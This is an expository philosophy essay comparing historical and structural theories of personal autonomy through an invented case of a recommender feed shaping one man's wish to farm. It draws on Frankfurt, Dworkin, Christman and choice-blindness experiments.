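# Historical and structural theories of autonomy, and how to judge preferences that AI systems have changed

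## What do historical and structural theories of autonomy disagree about?

Personal autonomy is self-government. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire, value or action when it is truly their own. The word comes from the Greek *autonomos*, which described city-states that governed themselves. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, people began to apply it widely to persons only in the European Enlightenment. Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued over what makes a desire someone's own. Some look only at how the desire fits the rest of the person's mind now, while others also look at how the person came to have it.

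The two approaches differ on the following invented case. Ines and Karl both want to leave the city and run a smallholding. Ines spent a winter considering it. She worked out the finances, spent two weekends working on a farm, and listened to a cousin who had tried it and moved back. Karl did none of this. Every evening he watched short videos chosen by a recommender system, a program that selects and orders what a user sees. The system detected that he lingered on clips of farm life and showed him more of them for months, but hardly ever one about debt or a bad harvest. By summer he wanted the life in the clips. Ines and Karl now want it equally strongly, would give the same reasons for it, and are both glad to want it.

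Karl could have changed without anyone setting out to change him. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes how social media feeds select content. From perhaps millions of items, the system draws some 500 that might interest the user and scores each by the engagement it predicts. In a simplified formula that Brown takes from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, the probability of a like has a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10. Expected viewing time adds to the score, and likely clickbait lowers it. Brown objects that such behavioural signals are a poor guide to people's higher-order desires, which are desires about their own desires, such as wanting not to want to smoke. This objection applies to somebody who scrolls and wishes they didn't, but not to Karl, who is content with what he now wants.

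According to structural theories, whether an attitude is autonomous depends only on the person's present psychology, such as whether the attitude coheres with the rest of their mind or whether they endorse it. Ines and Karl are alike in all these respects, so a structural theorist has to give both the same verdict. According to historical theories, autonomy depends partly on how the attitude came about, so the verdicts may differ. But a historical theorist could find nothing disqualifying in Karl's months of scrolling, perhaps because Karl would not mind learning how his preference arose. The philosopher John Christman has proposed roughly this kind of condition.

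### Attitudes, persons and responsibility

An attitude is any desire, preference, value or similar state that can move a person to act. The definition is deliberately broad, and includes both passing wants and values in the thin sense used in *Moral Responsibility* (Mele, 2025). To value something in this sense, a person must have some motivation towards it and believe it good.

Autonomy can belong to a single attitude or to a person as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives the example of addicted smokers, who may be autonomous people in general but unable to control this one habit. The question about Karl also concerns a single attitude, namely whether one of his preferences is authentic. He may govern the rest of his life as well as anyone, and he has what the same entry calls competency, meaning that he can reason and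 control himself.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, a plausible account must also credit most adults with autonomy in its basic sense, because it gives them the standing to make their own decisions and protects them from paternalism. A historical theorist therefore can't disqualify attitudes merely because parents, advertising or accident influenced them, since that would rule out nearly all attitudes.

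Much of the closest work on history is about moral responsibility, a related notion. John Martin Fischer, in a chapter of O'Connor and Sandis's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010), explains it as a kind of attributability. A person is responsible for an action when it is attributable to them in a way that makes them a fitting target of moral judgement, or of reactions such as gratitude and resentment. Whether they then deserve praise or blame is a further question. Fischer finds it striking that philosophers have written parallel literatures on autonomy and moral responsibility, with similar analyses and objections but little contact. For instance, Harry Frankfurt developed a theory of higher-order desires to explain responsibility, and Gerald Dworkin developed a similar one for autonomy.

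Philosophers disagree about how autonomy and responsibility are related, and so about how far a result about one carries over to the other. Fischer holds that responsibility is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient. If so, an argument that Karl was not responsible for moving to the country because he had been conditioned would also show that he did not move autonomously, but an argument that he was responsible would not settle whether he moved autonomously. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, also takes autonomy to entail responsibility. McKenna (2005), in *The Relationship between Autonomous and Morally Responsible Agency*, argues that on one reasonable account of autonomy neither is necessary for the other, so we could not safely infer anything about one from the other.

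Oshana (2002), in *The Misguided Marriage of Responsibility and Autonomy*, attributes part of the problem to confusing being an autonomous person with acting autonomously on a particular occasion. Only acting autonomously seems closely tied to responsibility for the act. Karl's case concerns a single preference, so it is closer to acting autonomously, and arguments about responsibility are relevant to it. Anyone who relies on those arguments still needs to explain why they also apply to autonomy.

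### The point in dispute

Historical and structural theories disagree about whether a person's present psychology alone determines if an attitude is autonomous. On a structural theory, it does, so if two possible people have the same present psychology, any attitude they share is autonomous in both or in neither. On a historical theory, an attitude can be autonomous in one such person and not in the other. In *A Modest Historical Theory of Moral Responsibility*, McKenna asks the corresponding question about responsibility, which is whether two agents who are alike in every nonhistorical property just before they act could differ in responsibility only because their histories differ.

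Structural theorists make the stronger claim. They hold that any two people with the same present psychology are equally autonomous, so one convincing pair who match in psychology but differ in autonomy would refute them. Historical theorists need only one such pair, and can grant that present psychology matters a great deal, or even that it settles the matter in most lives. This is why the debate relies heavily on invented cases. A structural theorist can respond to a proposed pair by looking for an overlooked difference between the two minds, or by accepting that the minds match and arguing that it is less strange than it sounds to judge both people equally autonomous.

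Ines and Karl do not have strictly the same present psychology, because Ines remembers a winter of doing the accounts and Karl remembers watching videos. Mele defines an agent's internal condition at a time as all the psychological truths about the agent at that time that leave open how the agent came to be that way. This includes Ines's apparent memory of doing the accounts, but not the fact that she did them. She and Karl still match in strength of preference, endorsement, and fit with their other values, which are the features structural theories usually rely on. Giving Karl a false memory of having done the accounts would remove the remaining difference, but it would make the example more far-fetched.

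McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, compares properties that depend on an object's history with properties that don't. Two burns may look exactly alike, but only the one caused by the sun is a sunburn. Similarly, a perfect counterfeit is not a genuine dollar bill. But two objects that weigh the same now do so whatever happened to them before. The historical theorist thinks that autonomy resembles the sunburn, and the structural theorist thinks that it resembles weight. The comparison shows that both positions are coherent, but gives no reason to prefer either.

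Historical and structural theorists agree, or should agree, that a person's earlier free choices can matter. McKenna describes two equally drunk drivers, one who freely chose to drink and drive and one who was force-fed two bottles of tequila and put behind the wheel. He points out that only the first is responsible for the crash. That responsibility is derivative, because it comes from an earlier free choice. The same presumably goes for attitudes. If Karl had installed the app in the hope that it would make him love farm life, his preference might be his own because of that choice, and a structural theorist could consistently say so. The two sides disagree about attitudes that don't come from such a choice.

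### Sorting the theories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) calls the most straightforward structural theories coherentist. On these accounts, people govern themselves when their motives are in harmony with whatever mental state represents their own point of view. Philosophers disagree about which state that is. Frankfurt says it is the person's highest-order desires, Gary Watson says it is their judgements about what is worth doing, and Michael Bratman adds their longer-term plans. On all three accounts, it doesn't matter where the state came from or whether it is rational or well informed.

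Other theorists require that people be able to recognise and act on a wide enough range of the reasons there actually are. Such an account depends on how the mind relates to the world outside it, so it is not structural. It need not be historical either, since a person has or lacks the ability now. Incompatibilists hold that motives do not reflect a person's authority if events beyond the person's control determined them. That is a claim about causes, often remote ones, but if determinism is true it counts against Ines as much as against Karl, so it does not distinguish them.

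Historical theories differ in what they require of the past. McKenna distinguishes positive conditions, which demand a history of the right kind, from negative ones, which only rule out a history of the wrong kind. Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold a positive view, on which responsible people must have come to see themselves, on appropriate evidence, as agents whom others can fairly praise and blame. Mele recommends a negative view. Roughly, people are not responsible for acts that come from values they cannot shed if they acquired those values in a way that bypassed their capacities to assess and control their own attitudes. An imaginary being that suddenly comes into existence with a complete adult mind has no past as an agent, so it fails any positive condition that calls for one, but it can still meet a negative condition.

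Taylor Cyr takes a middle position in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, arguing that a person's history cannot by itself undermine their responsibility for an action but can affect how responsible they are. A similar view of autonomy would use a structural test to decide whether an attitude is autonomous and let history affect the degree. Karl's preference would then be his own, but less so than Ines's.

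Writers use the labels for these theories inconsistently. As Knutzen notes, they often reserve "structural" for ahistorical views such as Frankfurt's and call historical views such as Christman's "procedural". Yet "procedural" is also a common name for a broader family of views, including Frankfurt's, that put no restriction on what an autonomous person may value. Knutzen classes Dworkin's theory as historical, while McKenna classes it as nonhistorical. Dworkin required that people be able to reflect on their desires, and that they do so in what he called procedural independence, free from manipulation and coercion. If the manipulation he excludes can lie wholly in the past, then two people with the same psychology can differ in autonomy on his account, and Knutzen's classification is the better one.

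Christman and Mele are also classified in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on personal autonomy groups them with theorists who base autonomy on responsiveness to reasoning, the capacity to evaluate one's motives in light of one's other beliefs and desires and adjust them accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on autonomy in moral and political philosophy presents them as theorists of personal history. Both descriptions can be right, since a theorist can hold that reasoning confers autonomy and that certain histories corrupt the reasoning. Writers on free will often call structural theories internalist and historical theories externalist, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism*. In discussions of autonomy, "externalist" can also describe theories that require responsiveness to real reasons, which may have nothing to do with history.

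### Drawing a history as a causal graph

Some criteria that researchers have proposed for AI systems use causal graphs to describe influences on people. These are diagrams whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. One such graph might have three variables: the amount of material about farm life that a person sees (M), how much they reflect on it (R), and the strength of their preference for that life (P). An arrow runs from M to R because the material gives the person something to think about. Another runs from R to P because reflection can change what they want. A third runs from M to P because the material may also influence the preference without reflection. A path is a chain of one or more arrows, so two paths lead from M to P: M → R → P and M → P.

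An intervention sets one variable from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it, and lets the effects follow. Suppose that R = 0.5M and P = 2M + 4R. Raising M by one unit then raises P by 2 directly and by 0.5 × 4 = 2 through reflection (R), for a total of 4. If a second intervention holds R fixed, the same increase in M raises P by only 2, which shows that the other 2 came through reflection. Intervening differs from observing. If we observe that R = 1, we can infer that M = 2 and therefore that P = 8, but if we set R to 1 in someone for whom M = 0, P will be only 4.

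Ines and Karl would need different numbers, because almost all of the influence on her runs through R, while almost all of the influence on him runs along the direct arrow, but both could end up with the same P. A structural theorist needs to know only what the two are like at the end, while a historical theorist wants to know which path carried the influence. Some proposed training objectives for AI systems similarly count only the effects that travel along chosen paths. The graph does not mark any path as legitimate, so we need a theory of autonomy to say which paths matter and why. Ines, too, may have reflected on material that somebody else selected, and the arrow from M to R looks the same whether the selection was fair or slanted.

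## Can a person's present endorsement make an attitude their own?

Karl wants a smallholding and is glad that he wants it. According to most structural theories, some form of this gladness makes the desire his own, but structural theorists disagree about what form it must take.

### Frankfurt's addicts

The best-known answer comes from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt calls a desire to do something first-order, and a desire about such a desire second-order. He uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will. Not all second-order desires are volitions. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them better, but does not want to act on it.

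Frankfurt then compares three addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and struggles against it. He wants to act on his desire to abstain, so he can truthfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The wanton addict may plan cleverly how to get the drug, but he has no preference about which of his desires should move him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, because he has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him.

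The craving is therefore the willing addict's own but not the unwilling addict's, although it is equally strong in both and has the same physical cause. If we judged only by the strength of desires, we would miss this difference. Karl is in much the same position as the willing addict, except that he could presumably give up the idea of a farm if he wanted to.

Frankfurt requires little of the endorsement. He says that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought and on any basis they like. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), he adds that people identify with the contents of their own minds by default, and that they may consent to a desire in weary resignation as well as with approval. The clearest exceptions are desires that people push away. A father who loves his son might have a sudden impulse to kill him, and recoil from it. He has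 the desire, but Frankfurt denies that he really wants to kill his son, or has even a weak reason to. Karl, by contrast, willingly goes along with his desire for a farm, and that is enough for Frankfurt even if Karl has never asked himself whether he wants to want one.

### What makes the higher-order desire one's own?

A second-order volition is itself a desire, so we can ask what makes it the person's own. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks whether somebody could be a wanton with respect to their second-order desires, and not care which of them prevails. If they could, adding second-order desires would only increase the number of conflicting desires. The regress objection is that if a second-order desire gets its authority from a third-order one, the same question arises about the third-order desire, and so on without end.

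Frankfurt had foreseen this objection. His example is a person who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. If asked whether he also wants to have that second-order desire, he can reply that the question does not arise, because he has already settled the matter. Frankfurt says the person's commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson finds this unsatisfactory. If a decisive commitment is just a refusal to go any higher, the stopping point is arbitrary. But if the commitment has its own authority, then the commitment makes the desire the person's own, and the ranking of desires into orders becomes secondary. Watson also thinks that people usually commit themselves directly to a course of action, without first forming desires about their desires.

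Frankfurt's later answer relies on wholeheartedness, which people have when the desire they act on is the one they want to act on and no higher-order desire conflicts with it. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he explained this as satisfaction, meaning having no interest in changing one's condition. Satisfaction does not require a further attitude of approval, so this avoids the regress. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, accepts that this solves the regress but argues that satisfaction is too weak as a criterion for being a person. It may also be too weak for ownership. After twenty years in a bad job, somebody may be too worn down to have any interest in changing their condition. Since Frankfurt counts resignation as consent, he seems committed to saying that this person's attitudes are fully their own.

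The regress is also one starting point for historical theories. According to Anderson (2008), in *Disputing Autonomy*, theorists who rely on second-order desires have responded to it in two ways. Frankfurt and Bratman appeal to the structure of the will, whereas Dworkin, Christman and Mele appeal to procedure. On a procedural view, a higher-order attitude can get its authority from how the person arrived at it, so it doesn't need the support of a still higher attitude.

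### Values, plans and coherence

Watson proposes replacing higher-order desires with values. A person's values are the principles and ends they would put forward, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as defining a good and defensible life. People can desire things they do not value at all. For example, a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face while seeing nothing good in doing so. Watson calls an action unfree when such a desire moves a person to act against their values.

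This gives Watson a different way to stop the regress. People can reject some of their values, but only from the standpoint of others they keep. They can't step back from all of their values at once and still have a point of view from which to judge. So no further state is needed to make the whole set of values one's own.

Watson also discusses attitudes that come from upbringing. People who grew up believing that divorce is always wrong may still feel guilty at the thought of it, although they no longer see any reason to stay married. Watson denies that this aversion is one of their values. It is not a value of theirs because it is independent of what they judge now, not because it came from their upbringing. If they still judged divorce to be wrong, the same upbringing would not count against the attitude.

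Watson later conceded that this account was too rationalistic. People sometimes commit wholeheartedly to something they don't think is best, or even particularly good, and they still seem to be governing themselves. Karl might think that his sister's work as a nurse is worth more than growing vegetables, and still want the farm without inner conflict.

Bratman relies on plans, which need not follow a ranking of what is best. In the essays collected in *Structures of Agency* (2007), he gives a central place to self-governing policies, which are standing intentions about which desires to treat as reasons in deciding what to do. Karl would have such a policy if he had resolved to give weight to his wish for a farm, and had therefore saved money and turned down a job that would have tied him to the city. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy, plans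 help make a person more than a sequence of mental states, so it is reasonable to think that they express where the person stands. On this account, a passing enthusiasm would not make an attitude someone's own. But the policy is a present state of mind, and someone who acquired it yesterday could have it as fully as someone who had followed it for years.

In *A Coherence Theory of Autonomy* (1993), Laura Ekstrom uses "preference" for a desire that a person has formed by asking what is good, and "acceptance" for a belief formed by asking what is true. A person's character consists of their preferences and acceptances, together with the capacity to form and revise them. A preference is authorised when it coheres with this character, which means roughly that the person can answer whatever in their character competes with it. They may judge the preference more worthwhile than its competitor,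 or have a further belief that neutralises the competitor. Ekstrom argues that such preferences are truly the person's own because they tend to last, the person can defend them, and the person is comfortable acting on them.

Under Ekstrom's coherence test, a one-sided feed can make a preference easier to authorise by keeping out beliefs that would have competed with it. Karl's preference is not authorised if he believes that small farms usually fail and has no answer to this. But he hardly ever saw a video about debt or a bad harvest, so he may have no such belief. Ines, by contrast, heard from a cousin who had given up farming, and had to find an answer.

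### Planting the endorsement along with the desire

Suppose that someone who knows the theories above wants Karl to long for a farm. Through some imaginary procedure, they give Karl the desire, the wish to be moved by it, a judgement that rural life is best, a policy of taking the desire seriously, and enough supporting beliefs to make these attitudes cohere. Karl wakes up and finds nothing in himself to object to. All of the theories imply that the desire is his own, since none of them sets a condition on where these attitudes came from.

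This planted-endorsement objection still applies even if wholeheartedness stops the regress, because a manipulator could produce wholeheartedness. Adding another requirement about the person's present mind does not easily avoid the objection. Matheson (2018), *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments*, describes a manipulated agent, Beth, who seems to be a counterexample to Frankfurt's conditions. Matheson notes that we could also stipulate that Beth's deliberation responds to reasons and that her reasoning fits her new character. A structural theorist who adds a requirement needs to explain why a sufficiently skilled manipulator could not make someone meet it.

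Frankfurt accepted the consequence. In a footnote to the 1971 paper, he supposes that someone else deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He concludes that both may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, just as two people who each flick a switch at the same moment may both be fully responsible for turning on a light. Frankfurt does not specify in the footnote whether the other person also produced the addict's delight. He resolves this ambiguity in *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975). In a passage that Cyr quotes in *Why Compatibilists Must Be Internalists*, Frankfurt writes that how a person came to identify with the springs of their action is irrelevant to freedom and responsibility.

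In a 2002 reply to Fischer, Frankfurt applied this view to manipulation. According to Cyr, he held that a manipulator may succeed in giving a person a whole new character, and that the person is then morally responsible for what they do because of it. The new attitudes must, however, be fairly well integrated into the rest of the person's mind. An isolated urge that clashed with everything else would fail this condition because it does not fit, whether it came from a manipulator or a fever.

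His main reason is that circumstances outside our control form all of us. If that does not prevent us from being responsible, he sees no reason why it should matter whether the circumstances were natural forces or another person's design. Cyr defends part of this argument by pointing out that everyone who is responsible for anything must have been responsible for some first action, which came from a character they were not responsible for forming. So not having shaped one's own character cannot by itself rule out responsibility.

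Frankfurt's 2005 lectures give a further reason, which applies to ownership as well as to responsibility. Aristotle held that we are responsible for our characters in so far as we helped to cause them. Frankfurt replies that what matters is taking responsibility for a character, which people do by identifying with some of their dispositions, whoever or whatever produced them. Conversely, people who brought a bad habit on themselves can renounce it and struggle sincerely against it. Frankfurt thinks they are then still responsible for having started it, but not for its persistence. He also argues that nothing violates or coerces a wholehearted person, because neither their desires nor their conduct goes against their will. Causes indifferent to us, or even blind chance, might produce this harmony.

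These arguments work well against the view that our attitudes must be entirely our own creation, but they are weaker against more modest historical theories. Even if outside circumstances shape everyone, it may still matter whether they did so by giving a person things to think about or by bypassing their judgement. Frankfurt's point about coercion also relies on the will the person has afterwards. If Karl had been devoted to city life in January and someone had replaced that devotion overnight, the change would have gone against the will he had at the time. Frankfurt can reply that Karl no longer has that will, but this assumes that only his present will counts, which the historical theorist disputes.

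### Choice blindness

Nobody can install a whole character in a person, but psychologists have misled people about what they had chosen and got them to endorse choices they had not made. They call the failure to notice the mismatch "choice blindness".

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of these trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Including people who said later that they had suspected something raised the figure to at most 26%. Participants who missed a swap usually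 explained their supposed choice, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. One said that they liked earrings, although the woman they had picked was not wearing any.

A preference between two strangers' faces is hardly central to anyone's character, so Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried the method on political views during the campaign for the 2010 Swedish general election. Participants said how they intended to vote and filled in a survey on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The experimenters secretly altered the answers to support the opposite side, then asked participants to explain them. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the overall score that placed them in the other camp. When asked again how they would vote, 48% were willing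 to consider changing coalition, compared with at most 10% of voters in ordinary polls.

Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether such changes last. In their first experiment, 140 people gave their opinions on political issues, and the researchers reversed some of the answers. One group was asked only to confirm their answers, while the other was also asked to give arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the reversals. When they rated the same issues again a week later, both groups had shifted towards the false answers, but those who had given arguments had shifted considerably more. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

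These findings are a serious problem for using endorsement as a practical test, for instance to limit how an AI system may change its users' preferences. People can sincerely endorse an attitude they did not hold a few minutes earlier, and give fluent reasons for it. Asking for reasons may also strengthen the attitude the question was meant to check. So Karl's ability to explain why he wants a farm is weak evidence that his reasons had anything to do with how he came to want one.

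But the experiments don't refute structural theories, because those theories concern what a person really endorses now. A participant who defends a face or a tax policy for a minute may not endorse it in Frankfurt's sense. No one asked the participants whether they wanted to be moved by their opinions, or checked how the opinions fitted with their other values. Where an opinion did change and last, Frankfurt could say that it had become the person's own. Whether that reply is plausible depends on what we already thought about planted endorsement. The experiments make it harder to dismiss the objection as science fiction, although planting a false survey answer, which people correct half the time, is very different from implanting a character.

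### Feeds that frustrate second-order desires

Brown applies a Frankfurt-style theory to recommender systems. One part of Brown's account of authenticity is volitional alignment, which people have when they act on desires that they reflectively endorse. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents, but deeply wants to be a painter, lacks volitional alignment. Brown thinks that feeds tend to reduce it because they rank content by behavioural signals. Suppose a user stops at a video for twelve seconds. They may have enjoyed it and want more like it, or it may have caught their eye although they think such videos are a waste of time. They may have hated it, or been talking to their spouse and not watched it at all. A system that records only the twelve seconds cannot distinguish these cases, and is likely to recommend more of the same in all of them.

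Some evidence suggests that people want to use such platforms less than they do. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), who let people set screen time limits that were hard to override. Although the researchers offered no reward for setting limits, 78% of people set ones that constrained their use and kept them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This is better evidence of a second-order desire than a statement in an interview, since these people gave up something they would otherwise have done. A structural theory explains well what is wrong in their case, without information about how they acquired the habit or the wish to cut down.

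It is less useful when the feed has influenced the second-order desires themselves. Brown accepts that people partly construct these desires, often in response to what others say to them. The lawyer might not realise that she wants to paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. Recommendations can have a similar effect. Brown describes a married bisexual man, Hao, who notices how much of his feed is for LGBTQ+ people and comes to want to explore that side of himself. Brown regards this as a gain because Hao treats the feed as a reason to ask himself questions rather than just deferring to it.

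In Brown's other example, Farah considers herself a progressive Muslim, but her feed is full of material for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and starts avoiding her conservative relatives. The system actually chose the material because of her neighbourhood. Farah may be wholehearted about her decision to avoid her relatives, so volitional alignment cannot explain what has gone wrong. Brown explains it through a second part of authenticity, self-understanding, and recommends that systems show users why they see what they see. Brown's explanation goes beyond a purely structural theory, because whether Farah understands herself depends on facts about the feed as well as on how her attitudes fit together.

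Even with this addition, Brown's account does not settle who formed a person's second-order desires, or whether that matters. Karl has no false theory about his feed and no wish to use it less. Brown discusses remedies including surveys that ask users what they would like to see, and recommender systems that users can instruct in conversation. These would help the people who set themselves screen limits. But Karl would ask for more videos about farms, and a system that supplied them would give him what he wants to want.

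## Must a person be able to accept how an attitude was formed?

Karl approves of his wish for a farm, but the feed that produced the wish may also have produced the approval. A historical theorist can instead ask whether Karl would mind how the wish was formed if somebody showed him the months of videos, explained why the system chose them, and told him what it left out. On some historical theories, the answer determines whether the wish is his own, so nobody else has to judge whether recommender systems are a good or a bad influence.

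### Dworkin's procedural independence

In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) held that people are autonomous when they identify with the influences that motivate them, provided that the process of identifying meets certain procedural constraints. In particular, it must not result from influences that make the identification alien to the person. Approval planted by a manipulator therefore doesn't count.

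It is hard to say which influences make an identification alien. Scott (2007), in *Informed Consent and Respect for Autonomy*, quotes Dworkin's examples, which include hypnotic suggestion, manipulation, coercive persuasion and subliminal influence. Dworkin thought that such influences subvert people's critical faculties, while others improve them, and he wanted a principled way to tell the two apart. Scott suggests settling for a list, and presuming that people acquired their second-order desires independently unless something on the list had influenced them. He admits that this may seem ad hoc. The list also can't be applied to Karl's case until somebody decides whether it should include one-sided feeds.

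In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin kept procedural independence but no longer required identification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he dropped that requirement partly in response to objections. He now thought autonomy depends on the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's reasons for acting, and to change one's preferences in light of the answer. He argued that brainwashing damages this capacity rather than any particular identification. He also thought that identification can come and go quickly, whereas autonomy is a feature of a whole way of living.

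Scott illustrates the weakness of the earlier view with a woman who wants to take the contraceptive pill but, because of her Catholic upbringing, wishes she did not want to. If identification is agreement between the two levels of desire, she can make her decision autonomous just by dropping that wish.

Vice (1999), in the thesis *Personal Autonomy*, criticizes the revised view on the grounds that a capacity gives people no control over their lives if they never use it. The revision also makes the theory less useful for judging a single attitude. Karl and Ines are both able to ask whether they identify with their wish for a farm, but that ability doesn't settle whether Karl's wish is his own.

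### Christman's 1991 conditions

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, returned to single desires and asked how they develop. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions for being autonomous with respect to a desire:

- The person did not resist the development of the desire when attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
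- This lack of resistance did not, or would not, occur under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
- The reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

People seldom watch their own desires develop, so the hypothetical half of the non-resistance condition is usually the one that applies. *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, which Christman published in the same year, explains what attending to a process and resisting it involve. To attend to a process, a person needs a relevantly full description of the reasoning or causes that led to the desire. To resist it is to be moved to try to counteract it, so being unable to stop a process does not amount to accepting it. Christman's example is his own desire to sleep when he would rather keep working. No amount of information about his body would stop him being tired, but he still doesn't count the desire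 as autonomous.

The verdict may depend on how the process is described. Christman allows any description that the person can grasp, as long as it doesn't obviously conflict with a true one at a deeper level. Karl could truly say that he watched a lot of videos about farming and came to like the idea, and he wouldn't object to that. But a program also tracked what held his attention and hardly ever showed him debt or a bad harvest, which might well bother him. These descriptions are consistent with each other, so Christman's rule allows both. We could say that only the longer one is complete in the relevant respects, but then we need to explain why the details missing from the shorter one are relevant.

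Factors that inhibit reflection include drugs, emotional stress and anything else that clouds a person's normal ability to reflect. Christman makes an exception for people who autonomously chose to expose themselves to such factors, as long as they had a clear head when they chose. Requiring a clear head also stops the regress that troubled theories of higher-order desires, because a person only needs to have had nothing clouding their mind, and doesn't need to have chosen to be clear-headed.

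The rationality condition is deliberately weak. It rules out obvious inconsistencies, such as preferring a farm to a flat, a flat to a boat, and a boat to a farm. It does not require good evidence, so Karl could pass while wrongly believing that smallholdings make a lot of money. Christman is wary of requiring good evidence because evidence comes in degrees, so any line between free and unfree actions might be arbitrary. He objects more firmly to requiring correct values because, as Isaiah Berlin warned, rulers could then override people's actual wishes in the name of their freedom.

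### An upbringing and a fox

Christman describes a woman whose culture has fiercely taught her that wives should be humble and subservient, however badly their husbands treat them. She then lives in a society where women have many opportunities. Her abusive husband tells her she can leave whenever she wants, but she wants to stay. Christman considers her unfree because her upbringing did not allow her to compare her emerging values with reasonable alternatives.

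It is less clear that she fails the non-resistance condition. She may not have resisted as a child, and if somebody explained her upbringing to her now, she might approve of it, because her values imply that girls should be raised this way. Her beliefs and desires may also be consistent. The case against her autonomy then depends on the condition about inhibiting factors, and on our willingness to count an upbringing as one.

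Childhood is a difficult case for the theory. Christman says his model applies to adults whose childhoods were not manipulative, and admits this assumption is highly artificial. He suggests that adults can look back and judge the practices that formed them separately from the preferences those practices produced. Adults are not autonomous with respect to the resulting traits if they would not have wanted such practices to form them, or if conditioning has left them unable to think clearly about the matter.

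An adaptive preference is one that people form because the alternatives are out of reach. Jon Elster's standard example, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), is the fox in the fable, who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If the fox comes to believe this only because it spares him disappointment, he is deceiving himself and fails Christman's rationality condition. But suppose he has no false belief about the grapes and just stops wanting them. His new preference is then autonomous only if he would not have resisted the change had he noticed that it was happening because he could not reach them. He might have resisted out of pride, or been grateful because he was tired.

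Christman discusses a human version, in which a slave loses the desire for freedom. He denies that the slave has become freer if the desire disappeared only because of the oppressive presence of the chains. He contrasts this with a Tibetan monk who has spent years meditating in one room and will never want to leave it. If somebody then chains the door, the monk loses no freedom, because the chain did not cause his preference.

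Richard Arneson disagrees. He holds that a contented slave is no freer than a miserable one, even if the contentment came from reflection. Christman replies that we doubt anyone could be truly indifferent to chains, so we don't take the change of character seriously. But Christman reaches his own verdict on the slave by assuming that the slave would have resisted the change. Some slaves, thinking clearly, might have welcomed relief from a hopeless longing. Their contentment seems to be autonomous under Christman's conditions, even though the chains caused it.

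### From resistance to alienation

In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, Christman admitted that two problems remained. One was that accidental and irrelevant factors could affect what a person would have done in a hypothetical situation. The other was that people may feel differently about a trait than about how they acquired it. For example, someone might love being able to play the piano but hate their teacher's methods.

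Forced schooling raises the same problem. Suppose a boy fought his reading lessons for years and grew into a man who loves novels. He resisted the development of this love while attending to it, so on the 1991 wording it isn't autonomous, which is hard to accept.

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman changed what the person has to assess from the trait's history to the trait itself, in light of that history. He imagines a woman who discovers she is devoted to a revolutionary cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, which she had forgotten. If this discovery would make her disavow the cause, her autonomy is in question. Someone else may think their upbringing was too restrictive but still accept how they turned out. The man who loves novels can say the same about his schooling.

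Christman gave the revised theory its full form in *The Politics of Persons* (2009). Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes its conditions, which concern a person's basic values and commitments rather than every desire. The person must be competent, which means being able to form effective intentions based on the value and having a general capacity to reflect critically on it. The value must also be authentic, which means the person would not be alienated from it after sustained, undistorted reflection, in a variety of conditions, on an adequate description of how it arose. To be alienated from a value is to feel and judge that it cannot be part of an acceptable story of one's life, given one's identity over time.

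Reflecting in a variety of conditions presumably reduces the influence of accidents such as a bad mood. The change to alienation also allows for mixed feelings. Christman thinks that wholehearted identification is too much to ask, because everyone has some inner conflict, while merely acknowledging a trait is too little, because people can admit that a trait is part of them and still want to be rid of it. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Politics of Persons*, Christman thinks it unrealistic to require that people be able to give up their deepest commitments, since some commitments define a person completely. People need to be able to change only the traits they are alienated from.

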